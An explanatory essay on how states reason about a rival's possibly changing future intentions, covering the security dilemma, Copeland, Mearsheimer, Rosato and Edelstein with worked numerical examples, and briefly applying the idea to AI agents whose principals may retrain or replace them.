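# Uncertainty about a rival's future intentions: when today's friendly state or AI agent may change

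## What it means for a rival's intentions to change

In international relations, uncertainty about intentions means that one state cannot be sure what another intends to do with its power, now or in the future. A neighbour that is friendly today may in five years have a new leader, a new form of government, or the same leader with different ideas. A state that disarms, or lets the neighbour grow rich and strong, will have to live with the result whoever governs that neighbour by then. Theorists disagree about how much this should worry states. Some, including Dale Copeland and John Mearsheimer, hold that states cannot rely on present goodwill. Others think that states can estimate and manage the risk, or even that an unknown future is a reason to cooperate for now.

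The American political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), approached the problem through Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch the stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. All of them prefer stag to rabbit, so nobody gains by cheating, but a hunter who suspects another will run may run first. Jervis thought states were in a worse position than the hunters, partly because a state that supports the status quo now may become dissatisfied later. Its leaders may be sincere, but "they cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". People change their minds, new leaders come to power, values shift, and new opportunities and dangers arise.

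Jervis argued that leaders cannot bind even their own future choices, let alone those of their successors. He also wrote in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) that a state can neither ignore the chance that others will turn aggressive nor credibly guarantee that it will stay peaceful itself. Theorists call this a commitment problem, a situation in which a player cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it may later want to break.

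### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Within a country, contracts partly solve commitment problems. If a supplier worries that a customer will have second thoughts, the two can sign a contract that a court will enforce, often against the customer's heirs or a firm's next owners too. But no authority stands above states to make and enforce law. Scholars call this condition anarchy, a term that does not imply that international life is chaotic.

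Anarchy produces the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis contrasted this with life in a city, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbors. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Other countries could fear these actions even if British leaders had no wish to take them.

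Doubt about the future can start the security dilemma even when nobody is hostile. Suppose two states are each correctly certain that the other is peaceful, but each buys some arms in case the other's next government is not. Each then sees that its neighbour has more arms than it did last year and has to work out what they are for.

### Types, motives, intentions and capabilities

Formal theorists use a state's "type" to mean what it wants and how bad it considers conflict to be. A state knows its own type, but others may not. The simplest models have two types. A security-seeker wants only to keep itself safe. An expansionist, which other writers call greedy, hostile or revisionist, would use force for gain even if it were safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser observed in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state presents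 a harder choice because of the security dilemma.

These labels are rough. Jervis pointed out that almost any state will try to improve its position at others' expense if it can do so with little sacrifice or risk, so he reserved "aggressive" for states willing to make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand. Some states also expand because they think nothing else will keep them safe. One of Catherine the Great's ministers held that "that which stops growing begins to rot". The choice of label can also depend on how far back one traces a state's reasons. Khrushchev seems to have put missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which looks like greed. But on Jervis's reading, he cared about Berlin mainly because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and prop up East Germany, which looks much more like fear. Whether a state counts as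 expansionist depends on what it would do if it were already safe, which outsiders can rarely observe.

An intention is narrower than a motive, which is the reason a state wants something. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that scholars have not defined intentions carefully enough, according to *Problems with Revisionism*, a summary by the Stanford research centre APARC. She wants the term kept distinct from aspirations, motives, preferences, objectives, goals and grand strategy. She defines intending something as "purposefully designing or manipulating means to achieve some end". She distinguishes outcome intentions, which concern what a state wants to bring about, from process intentions, which concern the methods it prefers for getting there.

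Mastro's essay *Chinese Intentions in the South China Sea*, written for a 2020–21 fellowship, gives a case in which all these things are distinct. Analysts dispute China's motive. Some think it wants to protect energy supplies and trade routes, while others point to a ruling party whose legitimacy may depend on controlling the sea. Mastro is firmer about the outcome intention, concluding that China wants de facto control, including sovereignty over the disputed islands and the power to set the rules in the waters around them. Its process intentions at the time were mainly to use economic, political and indirect military pressure, perhaps, she suggested, because it lacked the military capabilities for anything bolder.

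Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame uses "intentions" differently from Mastro. In International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he takes intentions to be a state's plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term, which is close to what Mastro would call process. He concludes that we can learn little about a state's intentions from its goals. A state that wants only security may pursue it peacefully, or may decide that it must eliminate its rivals to be secure.

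### Three doubts that are easy to confuse

When a government says it does not trust a rival's intentions, it may mean that it does not know what the rival wants now, that it suspects the rival of hiding something, or that it does not know what the rival will want later.

A state that doesn't know a rival's present aims lacks information. Rosato stresses in a brief for International Security that even in open democracies, only a handful of people hold the plans for using force against a major rival, and they want to keep them secret. Suspecting a rival of hiding its aims is worse than lacking information, because it makes the information a state does have hard to trust. A state planning an attack has reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may have reason to look fierce to deter others, so both friendly and fierce behaviour become ambiguous.

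Even if a government could solve both problems completely, by reading every file in the rival's archives and every mind in its cabinet, and found no plan or wish to attack, it would not know what a future cabinet would decide or whether the present one would change its mind. The knowledge would still be valuable. Jervis thought that if the Cold War was a security dilemma, much of the conflict would have disappeared had each side been able to see the other's motives or archives. Mastro, who believes that current intentions are "knowable to a great degree", concedes in APARC's summary that future ones are less so, because states have not formulated them yet. Rosato is far more pessimistic than she is about knowing current intentions, but he agrees that future ones are harder to know. Irfan (2023), in a review of Rosato's later book, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, describes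 the book's theory as having two separate prongs, one about access to information and one about "the so-called problem of the future".

A type change is a real change in what a player wants, so a government that has already decided to behave well for ten years and then attack does not change type when it attacks. It intends to attack now. That plan would be hard to expose, but in Mastro's terms it is a current ambition, because the leadership has already settled on it.

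If a neighbour is friendly for ten years and then attacks, it may have hidden its type all along, or its type may have changed. The two cases can look identical to the victim. The old evidence was misleading if the neighbour hid its type, but if the type changed, the evidence was sound and then went out of date.

This matters because theorists' main remedy for mistrust, the costly signal, is aimed at hidden types. A costly signal is evidence of good intentions because a hostile type would lose too much by imitating it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, list examples such as cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand and buying mainly defensive weapons. An expansionist gives up more by doing these things than a security-seeker does. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed with a formal model that such signals can reassure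 if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes tested a two-round version of Kydd's model in the laboratory. A security-seeker gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the partner exploits it. An expansionist has the same payoffs with the top two swapped, so it prefers exploiting a cooperative partner to cooperating with it. Each player's type stays fixed across both rounds, so what a player learns about its partner in the first round still holds in the second. If the partner's type could change between rounds, even a perfectly honest signal in round one might no longer be accurate in round two.

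With the same payoffs, let t be the probability that the partner is a security-seeker and will cooperate, and assume that an expansionist will not. Cooperating is then worth 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, and defecting is worth t, so a security-seeker does better by cooperating whenever t is above one half. Suppose it is certain that its partner is a security-seeker today, but the partner may turn expansionist before the next round with probability s, the switching rate. For the next round t falls from 1 to 1 − s, so cooperation still makes sense unless s is above one half, which would be an extremely high rate. But if the loss from being exploited rises from 1 to 20, t must be above 20/21, a little over 95 per cent, for cooperation to make sense. A switching rate of 5 per cent is then enough to make defecting the better choice.

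Even when a state is certain of a rival's present intentions and knows they could change, the right policy still depends largely on how likely the change is and how bad it would be to be caught out. Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars fits this quite well. Britain, an island with stable politics, could safely wait until an adversary had made its aims plain and stop it then. Austria had strong powers on every side and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself. The two governments could have judged a neighbour equally reliable and still have needed different policies.

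Some signals are a limited guide to a leader's later behaviour. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of signal. A leader can sink costs, by paying now for something like mobilising troops, or tie hands, by making a commitment in front of a domestic audience that will punish him for breaking it. Tying hands restrains a leader who changes his mind, at least somewhat. It is less clear whether it restrains his successor, particularly if the successor took power by removing that audience.

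### Changes of type and changes of power

Jervis's list of what can change was short, and other writers have added to it. The clearest case is a new leader, which complicates the idea of a state's type because the state can change without anyone changing their mind. Irfan criticizes Rosato's book for not explaining how individuals' intentions add up to the intention of a state. When asking about change, it is probably enough to treat the type as belonging to whoever has the power to decide, so that an election or a coup can replace it overnight.

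A new regime can bring a larger change, since it can replace the whole group from which leaders come and the beliefs they share. It can be dangerous even if it isn't greedy. Henry Kissinger, whom Jervis cites, argued that revolutionary regimes disrupt international politics chiefly because they are so insecure that nobody can reassure them. Values can also drift while the same government stays in place, and sitting leaders can change their minds. Rosato's brief for International Security lists some outside events that may lead them to do so: shifts in the balance of power, new technology, and allies changing sides.

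A state that grows stronger may act quite differently even though its motives have not changed. Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* separates three influences on a state's strategy: its motives, the material conditions that determine its military capabilities, and its information, especially about the adversary's motives. A rival's type changes only when its motives change, but the rival can also start to look more threatening because its capabilities have grown or because an observer has learned something that was true all along.

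One of the large uncertainties Mastro identified was whether China's methods in the South China Sea would change once it had better military options. If they did, its process intentions would have changed, though its type might not have. She also expected some continuity, because a rising power probably took its future strength into account when it set its current aims. In the Korean War, intentions may have changed without even a change in capabilities. Many in the West took North Korea's attack in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Jervis, drawing on Soviet documents released later, judged that Stalin approved the invasion only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist.

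Growing power can change a state's aims as well as its means. Jervis noted that a state which gains power usually takes on new commitments, and then needs more power to meet them. He quoted the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he discovered a new region that Britain had to guard in order to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. On a strict reading, Britain's type had not changed, since it wanted a safe India throughout, though this might have made little difference to people living near the newest gateway. If such expansion continues, a state may come to value its outlying positions for themselves. Its type has then changed too, though it would be hard to say when.

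The question also arises for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating a purchase with another firm's system. Such an agent has a principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts and who can instruct, alter or replace it. Others may come to trust the agent after a long record of fair dealing, and its principal may then retrain it, fine-tune it (train it further on new data, which changes its weights and can change its behaviour), update it or hand it to a new owner. An agent can have a type in the sense used here if its conduct follows some pattern of aims that someone can alter, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Jervis's remark about successors applies almost word for word, because whatever assurance an agent gives today, it may have no say over the version that its principal runs next month. The change may also be harder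 to notice than a change of government, which usually makes the news. A firm could swap one model for another between two messages, and the other party might have only the next reply to judge by.

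## The view that present goodwill guarantees nothing

Few theorists of international relations deny that a friendly state may later turn hostile. Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, attributes this worry even to defensive realists, who think world politics is often fairly benign. Alexander Wendt, a critic of realism, accepted in a reply to John Mearsheimer that states cannot be completely certain of one another's intentions. Pessimists go further and argue that this uncertainty can make states compete, and sometimes fight, even when none of them has yet turned hostile.

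Dale Copeland, Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato have each argued for a version of this view. All three defend structural realism, the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power explain most of what happens between states. But they disagree about when a state should be afraid and how much it should do in response.

### Fear of decline

Copeland, of the University of Virginia, made his argument in a review of Wendt's book *Social Theory of International Politics*. Wendt, a constructivist, thinks that the ideas states share about one another shape what they want. On his account, anarchy has no fixed consequences. Until the seventeenth century, states mostly treated each other as enemies and put no limits on violence. Since then they have mostly behaved as rivals, who may fight but do not try to eliminate one another, and some democracies have lately begun to behave as friends. Wendt argues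 that diplomacy can move states from one of these patterns to another, because a state that others treat as a friend may come to think of itself as one.

Wendt also argued that anarchy would be fairly peaceful if every state wanted only to keep what it had, so realists who predict conflict must be quietly assuming that some states are aggressive. Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, answered that uncertainty is enough to cause conflict. Two states that seek only security may fight because neither can tell that the other does too. Even if each is fairly sure about the other today, it knows that the other "might change its spots later on".

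His argument about the future, which Guzzini and Leander reprinted in *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), goes roughly as follows:

1. No authority above states will rescue one that a stronger rival attacks.
2. A rival that wants only security today may later acquire motives for expansion.
3. Such changes often come from the rival's domestic politics, which other states' diplomacy can influence only a little.
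4. A rival that turns aggressive is far more dangerous if it has become the stronger side by then.

A state that expects to lose power relative to a rival has reason to fear the loss, even if it is confident that the rival is peaceful now.

The third premise is aimed at Wendt, whose theory explained how states change each other through interaction but set aside what goes on inside them. Other constructivists study domestic politics and stress how much it can remake a country. Copeland thought this put Wendt in an ironic position, because if a revolution or an election can change what a country wants regardless of how its neighbours have treated it, years of good diplomacy give those neighbours little protection. The more easily domestic politics can remake a state, the more a prudent rival has to worry. Constructivists are usually hopeful about states' ability to change because it means enemies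 can become friends, but it also means a friendly state can become hostile.

I think Wendt's theory contains a partial answer.

Wendt argued that a state's identity rests in knowledge shared by many people and does not depend on what any one of them thinks. If so, a new leader does not automatically change the state's type, and the habits that make hostile relationships slow to improve should also make friendly ones slow to decay. Copeland would probably respond that outsiders cannot tell how deep those habits go. Wendt accepted that some states follow peaceful norms only because it suits them for the moment, and their cooperation looks much like sincere cooperation to outsiders. Copeland considered the dispute open, partly because Wendt had offered little historical evidence for his side.

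Copeland's book *The Origins of Major War* connects the argument to trends in power, focusing on a dominant state that expects to decline and wants to maximize its chance of survival. According to adambrown.info's reading notes on the book, the state's choice depends on how strong it is now, how far it will probably fall and how likely the fall is. It also depends on whether a hard-line policy would stop the decline, how much that policy would raise the risk of an unintended major war, and how likely the rising state is to attack later. A possible change in the rising state's intentions affects this last factor.

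Suppose, using invented numbers, that a peaceful rival has a 10 per cent chance of turning expansionist over the next twenty years, and that it would attack only if it had also become the stronger side. Let d be the chance that it becomes stronger if nobody stops it, and assume this is independent of whether it turns expansionist. Waiting then carries a risk of war of 0.1 × d. Suppose also that a hard line would certainly keep the rival weaker but has a 4 per cent chance of accidentally causing an equally bad war. The hard line is safer only if d is above 40 per cent. A state that puts d at 90 per cent faces a 9 per cent risk if it waits, so it should take the hard line. If it puts d at 20 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent and it should leave its rival alone.

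If volatile politics raised the chance of the rival turning hostile from 10 to 30 per cent, the threshold for d would fall from 40 per cent to about 13. This illustrates Copeland's point about changeable states. In all of these cases the rival is peaceful when the state makes its choice and will more likely than not stay peaceful, and the state that turns to confrontation is also a security-seeker.

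### Fear without decline

Mearsheimer, of the University of Chicago, thinks that great powers should fear one another whether or not they are in decline. Kenneth Waltz, whose work inspired most structural realists, claimed to derive competition from the assumptions that the system is anarchic and that states want to survive. In *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interview, Mearsheimer objected that states which only want to survive have no reason to attack each other, and so no reason to be afraid. He argued that competition requires at least a chance that some state is aggressive or will become so. He borrowed a comparison from the political scientist Randall Schweller, who said that people who had never experienced crime would have no use for the idea of security.

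His full list of premises, which he repeated at a lecture in Athens, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories* (2026), has five items:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some capacity to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, least of all its future ones.
4. Survival is every state's principal goal.
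5. States are broadly rational in pursuing it.

States therefore have to fear one another. Their best way to survive is to be very powerful, ideally by dominating their region as the United States does.

The 2006 interviewer challenged the last step, asking why uncertainty about future intentions should make a state behave aggressively now. He suggested that the state would miss chances to cooperate and turn potential enemies into friends. Mearsheimer replied that another state might always attack "at some point down the road", and that no leader can know whether it will. A victim would have nobody to call, which he names the 911 problem after the American emergency number. He argued that states try to gain power at each other's expense because others do not dare attack a very powerful state. He accepted that they sometimes miss opportunities for peace this way, but said that they have no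 choice if they hope to survive.

The answer works only if competing is safer. A state that seeks power at its neighbours' expense gives them reason to arm, to form alliances against it, or even to strike first. The interviewer similarly suggested that a careful state might find a way between assuming the worst, which can be self-defeating, and assuming the best, which invites exploitation. His example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who cut forces that were useful for surprise attack and stopped treating the Third World as an ideological battleground. Western governments gradually stopped suspecting a trick. Mearsheimer thought this change was mostly due to the collapse of Soviet power. He then asked how, in general, a state could assure others about its goals "now and especially in the future".

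Gorbachev's military cuts were evidence of his own intentions, but much weaker evidence of the intentions of whoever would govern in Moscow twenty years later. The cuts did give the West some protection against a hostile successor, because armies take time to rebuild. But this protection came from reduced capabilities, and would have been just as useful if Gorbachev had been insincere.

Mearsheimer also told the interviewer that it would be fatal to his theory if anyone showed that states can communicate their intentions. He may have conceded too much, since he could have replied that even a perfect signal of present intentions leaves future ones uncertain. Glaser and Kydd raise a more damaging objection when they argue, in different ways, that states can estimate the risk and need not assume the worst.

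Mearsheimer's answer on Iraq suggests that he makes such estimates himself. The interviewer asked whether his logic justified the 2003 invasion, since nobody could be sure what would happen to an Iraqi nuclear arsenal in ten or fifteen years. This would have been a preventive war, one started for fear of facing a stronger opponent later. Mearsheimer said that, as an American, he would gladly take away every other country's nuclear weapons if he could do it easily. But he had expected the war to be a disaster and preferred containment, even if that meant living with Iraqi nuclear weapons. He said the same calculation had applied to the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War.

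For Mearsheimer, uncertainty about the future always gives a state a reason to want more power, but the state must still consider what it would have to give up to get it. His preference for containment also relied on a forecast. He was confident that Saddam Hussein would not use nuclear weapons against the United States, because retaliation would have made it suicide. This forecast depends on Saddam's desire to survive, not his goodwill, so it is consistent with the five premises. But it means that leaders can predict some of a rival's behaviour well enough to act on, whatever they believe about its intentions.

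Mearsheimer has since varied the wording of his third premise. In 2006 he called future intentions "simply unknowable". In *War and International Politics* (2025) he calls them difficult to discern with confidence, and cites Rosato's book on the subject. The milder claim is easier to defend, but less follows from it, because a government can sometimes make a useful estimate of something difficult to discern. Mearsheimer probably has not changed his mind. In Athens a year later, he said again that one can "never know" other states' intentions, that these could change overnight, and that states therefore tend to assume the worst or look at capabilities instead. He recalled asking Zbigniew Brzezinski, the former US national security adviser, what China would intend in twenty or thirty years, and pointed out that Brzezinski could not even have told him who would be in charge.

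The 2025 article adds an argument about stakes. Mearsheimer writes that people worry about political violence even when it is unlikely, because the consequences are so horrible. War can threaten a state's existence, so leaders take even a modest chance of it seriously. He says great-power wars are unlikely, particularly between countries whose nuclear arsenals could survive a first strike. This argument is better than the one he gave in 2006, because it explains why a small risk might justify costly precautions. But he defines survival broadly, to include keeping all of a state's territory and controlling its domestic politics. Losing a province is much less bad than what happened to Nazi Germany in 1945, and a remote chance of a smaller loss cannot justify as much precaution.

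The article's historical examples are less helpful on whether states change type. Mearsheimer notes that in 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan and with the Soviet Union against Germany, and that within a few years it was at odds with both allies and friendly with both former enemies. A change of type is a plausible explanation for China, whose government changed in 1949. But Stalin ruled the Soviet Union before and after its break with Washington. Losing their common enemy could have divided the two countries even if neither had changed what it wanted. Mearsheimer also paraphrases Lord Palmerston's remark that states have permanent interests and no permanent friends, which is a reason to doubt that alliances will last but implies that the underlying motives stay much the same.

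Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, applies the theory to 226 years of great-power competition and to the next fifty years. According to India's World's summary of the article, he calls the search for security an enterprise that "never goes away". He thinks at least one major crisis between the United States and China is likely in those fifty years. He considers future intentions unknowable and bases the forecast on anarchy and the distribution of power, which he thinks will push the two countries into competition whoever leads them.

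The same summary reports nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, and no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. States could not be sure of each other's future intentions in either period, so something else, such as the number of great powers or the arrival of nuclear weapons, must explain why the first was so much bloodier.

### Present intentions and the problem of the future

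Rosato pays closer attention than Copeland or Mearsheimer to how a state might find out what its rival intends. His theory, which he calls intentions pessimism, can be put like this:

1. A state's plans for using force are in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide or misrepresent them.
2. Indirect evidence from the state's domestic character or its behaviour is too unreliable to make up for this.
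3. Even if a rival could discover those plans, it could not know what they would be later, because intentions change.
4. Great powers that lack confidence in each other's intentions see unfavourable shifts in power as threatening, and respond by strengthening their forces and alliances.

Therefore, great powers compete for security, and the competition can lead to arms races, crises and sometimes war.

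The first two premises are about the present. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) defends them against scholars who think that outsiders can infer a state's intentions from its form of government or its conduct. Rosato's later brief for International Security gives examples. Historians with archives and hindsight still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination in Europe, so its neighbours could hardly have been sure at the time. A state would struggle to show peaceful intentions by buying only defensive weapons, because these are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. Governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not separate the two. Great powers also seldom cut their arms deeply, because that could leave them exposed.

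Rosato calls the third premise the problem of the future, and he thinks it is much the worse of the two difficulties. In the brief he writes that the obstacles to reading current intentions "pale" beside it. A critic has to answer both halves of the theory, because proving that governments can read each other's present intentions perfectly would refute the first two premises but not the conclusion.

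Rosato also suggests that change makes a state's present intentions harder to judge. A state's past actions may be a guide to its intentions, he writes, if it has the same leader with the same goals, working in the same domestic and international conditions. But these things keep changing, so an observer has to decide whether a rival is still the same in these respects before using its record to judge what it wants now.

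If Rosato's condition is applied strictly, though, no record would be much use, since no two years are exactly alike. Some changes are larger than others. A government that wins re-election and keeps its foreign minister has changed less than one that falls to a coup. Rosato's brief lists the kinds of event that alter intentions, but not how often they do so or by how much. Irfan takes him to mean that nobody can predict when intentions will change or in which direction. Even if this is true of any particular country, it may still be possible to estimate how common such changes are, just as insurers can estimate how many drivers will crash this year without knowing which ones.

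This gap matters most for Rosato's boldest conclusion, that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise, because neither side can persuade the other that it "has and will always have" peaceful intentions. Nobody could meet that standard. People rarely demand it of business partners or spouses, though they can usually go to court if they are betrayed. Rosato's argument is most convincing for a state in the position of Jervis's Austria, for which a single mistake could be fatal.

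### When the three arguments give different advice

Suppose two great powers are equally strong, their economies are growing at the same rate, and each has good evidence that the other wants only security. By Copeland's argument, neither has much reason to take a harder line. If either turned expansionist, it would face an equal, and neither expects to grow weaker. Mearsheimer would still expect both to look for an advantage, since each would be safer if it were stronger. Rosato would doubt that their evidence is as good as they think, and would expect them to maintain their forces and alliances.

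Copeland argues that the serious danger begins when one state's economy starts to grow faster than the other's. The slower-growing state is then more likely to start an arms race or a war, and it may do so even though it wants only security and the other side has done nothing hostile. The faster-growing state has reason to wait, because its position improves every year. Rosato would also expect the shift to cause alarm, since states that doubt each other's intentions are quick to see a threat in any loss of relative power.

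Mearsheimer would expect the shift to increase a fear both states already had. He writes in the 2025 article that the balance of power "invariably shifts over time", so even a state that is safe today has to consider that it may not stay safe. He also does not expect the rising state to be patient. In Athens he said that the Chinese would be "out of their mind" not to try to dominate East Asia.

Their views also point to different remedies. If Copeland is right, governments can reduce the danger without proving that they will always be peaceful. They might slow the shift in power, or persuade the declining side that its decline will be small or is unlikely to continue. If Mearsheimer is right, these measures would bring temporary relief at best, because a state is secure only when it dominates its region, and only one state in each region can do that. On Rosato's view, learning more about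 a rival would help less than most governments hope, because the rival's future intentions matter most and have not been decided yet.

Copeland's version is probably the easiest of the three to defend. It requires only that future intentions be uncertain enough to make a loss of power dangerous, not that they be completely unknowable. It is also easier to test because it predicts that tension will rise when a leading state expects to decline and ease when it does not. Decades of calm between two evenly matched powers would fit Copeland's argument well. Mearsheimer would have trouble explaining them unless he counted routine spying and military planning as competition. If he did, it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong.

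## The view that an unknown future can favour cooperation now

Scholars often group David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, with Copeland, Mearsheimer and Rosato. He agrees with them that nobody can be sure what a rising power will want once it is strong, and that its aims may change as it grows. Mearsheimer concludes from this that states should seek as much power as they can, but Edelstein thinks the uncertainty often leads states to cooperate. He tries to explain why in an article, *Managing Uncertainty* (2002), and a book, *Over the Horizon* (2017).

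In *When Right Makes Might*, Goddard (2018) distinguishes accommodation, containment and confrontation as ways an established power can respond to a rising one. Accommodation means letting the rising power grow, and may include helping it. Containment means arming, finding allies or supporting threatened countries, so that the rising power can grow but cannot harm the established power's core interests. Confrontation means trying to reverse the rise through sanctions, exclusion from alliances and institutions or, at the extreme, war.

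Established powers often accommodate a rising state, which is odd if the future is as worrying as the pessimists think. They are strongest relative to a newcomer at the start of its rise, when stopping it would be easiest. But Goddard points out that competing with a state whose aims are limited wastes resources at best, and at worst starts a spiral towards war. Pessimists worry mostly about trusting a state that later turns hostile, while Edelstein gives more attention to the opposite mistake of using resources to resist a threat that would never have appeared.

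### Intentions that others can still shape

In the 2002 article, Edelstein asked how governments form beliefs about a rising power's intentions and how they act on them. On his account, they look at the rising power's behaviour and domestic character, such as its form of government, and revise their view as evidence arrives. Rosato would object that this evidence is unreliable, but Edelstein was mainly explaining how governments behave, and governments can act on beliefs that lack good grounds.

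A government that concludes that a rising power will stay hostile whatever happens has little reason to be generous and turns to containment. A government that is unsure has more to gain from engagement, especially if it thinks it can still shape the rising power's intentions. Trade might give people in the other country a stake in peace. A concession might help moderate leaders there show that moderation works, while early containment might give their opponents evidence against moderation.

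Engagement is partly an attempt to lower the switching rate, the yearly chance that a peaceful state will turn expansionist. If that rate is 3 per cent and a state that turns never turns back, the chance that it will have turned within twenty years is about 46 per cent. If friendly treatment lowers the rate to 2 per cent, the twenty-year chance falls to about 33 per cent. If containment raises the rate to 5 per cent, the twenty-year chance rises to about 64 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that an established power with only slight influence over a rival's politics could have good reason to use it.

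Rosato worries that a rival's leaders have not yet decided what they will do later, but this is also an opportunity for a government that believes it can influence their decision. Copeland's doubts about such influence still apply, so the case for trying to shape intentions is strongest when a rising power's leaders are still debating what to do and care how outsiders treat them.

The attempt is risky even then. Concessions strengthen a state that was hostile all along, and an undecided one may learn from them that it can gain by making demands. It can also be hard to tell when the policy has failed. A government that believes it can shape a rival's intentions may respond to each disappointment by trying harder, and turn to containment later than it should.

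### Paying now or perhaps paying more later

In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein added another influence on policy: how far ahead leaders look. According to Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), an introduction to an interview with him, the book is about when states cooperate with rising powers for short-term gain and when they try to constrain them.

He defines leaders with short time horizons as those who concentrate on the immediate future and do not expect the general state of affairs to change dramatically. Leaders with long time horizons think about the world that will exist after some foreseeable but uncertain change, such as a rising power catching up with their own country. Two ministers could therefore both make ten-year plans but have different time horizons, if only one of them plans for a world in which the balance of power has shifted.

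Edelstein calls the resulting choice a now-or-later dilemma. Competing now certainly requires an established power to spend on weapons and lose some trade, while waiting may lead to much greater losses or none at all. *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a review of Edelstein's book by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, notes that the threat can disappear if the newcomer's growth stalls or its intentions turn out to be tolerable.

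Suppose a government could successfully contain a growing neighbour today at a cost of 100, with 80 in military spending and 20 in lost trade. Cooperating costs nothing now, but if the neighbour is both strong and hostile in twenty years, dealing with it will cost 400. A government that did not discount this later cost would choose containment whenever it thought the chance of having to pay it was above 25 per cent.

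Governments usually care less about distant costs than present ones. If this government discounts future costs by 5 per cent a year, a cost of 400 in twenty years counts for only about 151 today. Containment is then worthwhile only if the chance of a strong and hostile neighbour is above about 66 per cent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is about 31 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree that the neighbour had an even chance of becoming strong and hostile, yet choose opposite policies, because the one with the higher discount rate would cooperate.

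Waiting also gives the government time to learn. Suppose that after ten years it will know for certain whether the neighbour is becoming a threat, and that dealing with the threat then would cost 200. Even with no discounting, it should contain the neighbour at once only if it puts the chance of a threat above 50 per cent. But the benefit depends on getting the warning in time. If the neighbour shows no sign of becoming a threat until the nineteenth year, the government again faces a cost of nearly 400.

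Discounting only roughly captures Edelstein's idea. A leader with what Edelstein calls a short horizon may not consider distant harm at all, because he is busy with other things. Most governments also can't reliably estimate the chance that a rival will be hostile in twenty years. When the probability is a guess, leaders are likely to give more weight to the known burdens of competing and the known profits from trade. The leaders who would bear those burdens may also expect to leave office before anyone finds out whether competing was necessary.

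The example raises the question of how much uncertainty contributes to cooperation in the theory. A leader who cared nothing about the future would cooperate even with a state he knew would attack in twenty years. Edelstein's argument depends on both uncertainty and short horizons, with doubt about the distant future making it easier to justify attending to the present. The two factors are hard to separate in practice. In a post about the book for the Page 99 Test blog, Edelstein (2017) wrote that Britain in the 1920s was too focused on short-term economic challenges to address the potential long-term threat from Germany. On that description, Britain's economic troubles may have mattered at least as much as any doubt about what Germany would want.

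Another explanation doesn't depend on long-term uncertainty. Treistman (2017), in *The Preemptive Paradox*, a doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University, argues that great powers rarely try to stop newcomers because their existing rivals worry them more. An existing rival can do serious damage now, whereas a newcomer is still relatively weak. In the Seven Years' War, for instance, Britain was more concerned with countering French power than with the rise of Prussia.

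A similar theory, which realists call buck-passing, is that established powers leave a newcomer alone because they hope someone else will deal with it. According to the Takshashila Institution, Edelstein replies that buck-passing can explain why a state does not compete with a rising power, but not why it cooperates with one. This reply works less well against Treistman, because a state with a dangerous rival has an obvious reason to court a newcomer as a partner.

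A better test would be a case in which the established power had no comparable rival. American policy towards China after the Cold War comes close. The Takshashila Institution observes that the collapse of the Eastern Bloc removed the United States' pressing need to work with China against the Soviet Union, yet trade between the two countries then expanded dramatically. That fits Edelstein's theory better than Treistman's. It isn't a clean test, because terrorism became a different kind of urgent threat to the United States after the attacks of September 2001, and China offered to help against it.

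### Why a rising power benefits from doubt

Edelstein thinks that the time horizons of rising and established powers often move in opposite directions. While a rising power is patient, others can concentrate on what they gain from dealing with it. Once it becomes assertive, they have to think about what it will do when it is stronger, and they start to compete. Deng Xiaoping's advice that China should hide its capabilities and bide its time fits the patient phase well.

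A rising power therefore has reason to encourage doubt about both its intentions and its prospects. It would presumably do even better if everyone were certain that it would always be peaceful, but it cannot prove that, so doubt is the best it can get, and is often enough. Established powers that disagree about whether a newcomer is dangerous will find it hard to form an alliance against it, and each has some reason to take the available profits in the meantime. Vagueness also leaves the rising power's future leaders free to choose, with no precise promise for others to hold against them.

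A state's patience is weak evidence of its type, because security-seekers, expansionists waiting to act and states whose leaders are still undecided all want to avoid containment. Any of them may trade, reassure their neighbours and avoid crises for decades.

Edelstein argues that established powers stop doubting a rising power's intentions when it acts assertively, or when it responds badly to a diplomatic "litmus test", a proposal or agreement that they use to probe those intentions. The Takshashila Institution reports that he recognises problems with these tests. A state that suspects a test will be on its best behaviour, while one that does not realise how much others will read into its answer may see little risk in being difficult. The result may therefore show only whether the state understood that it was being tested.

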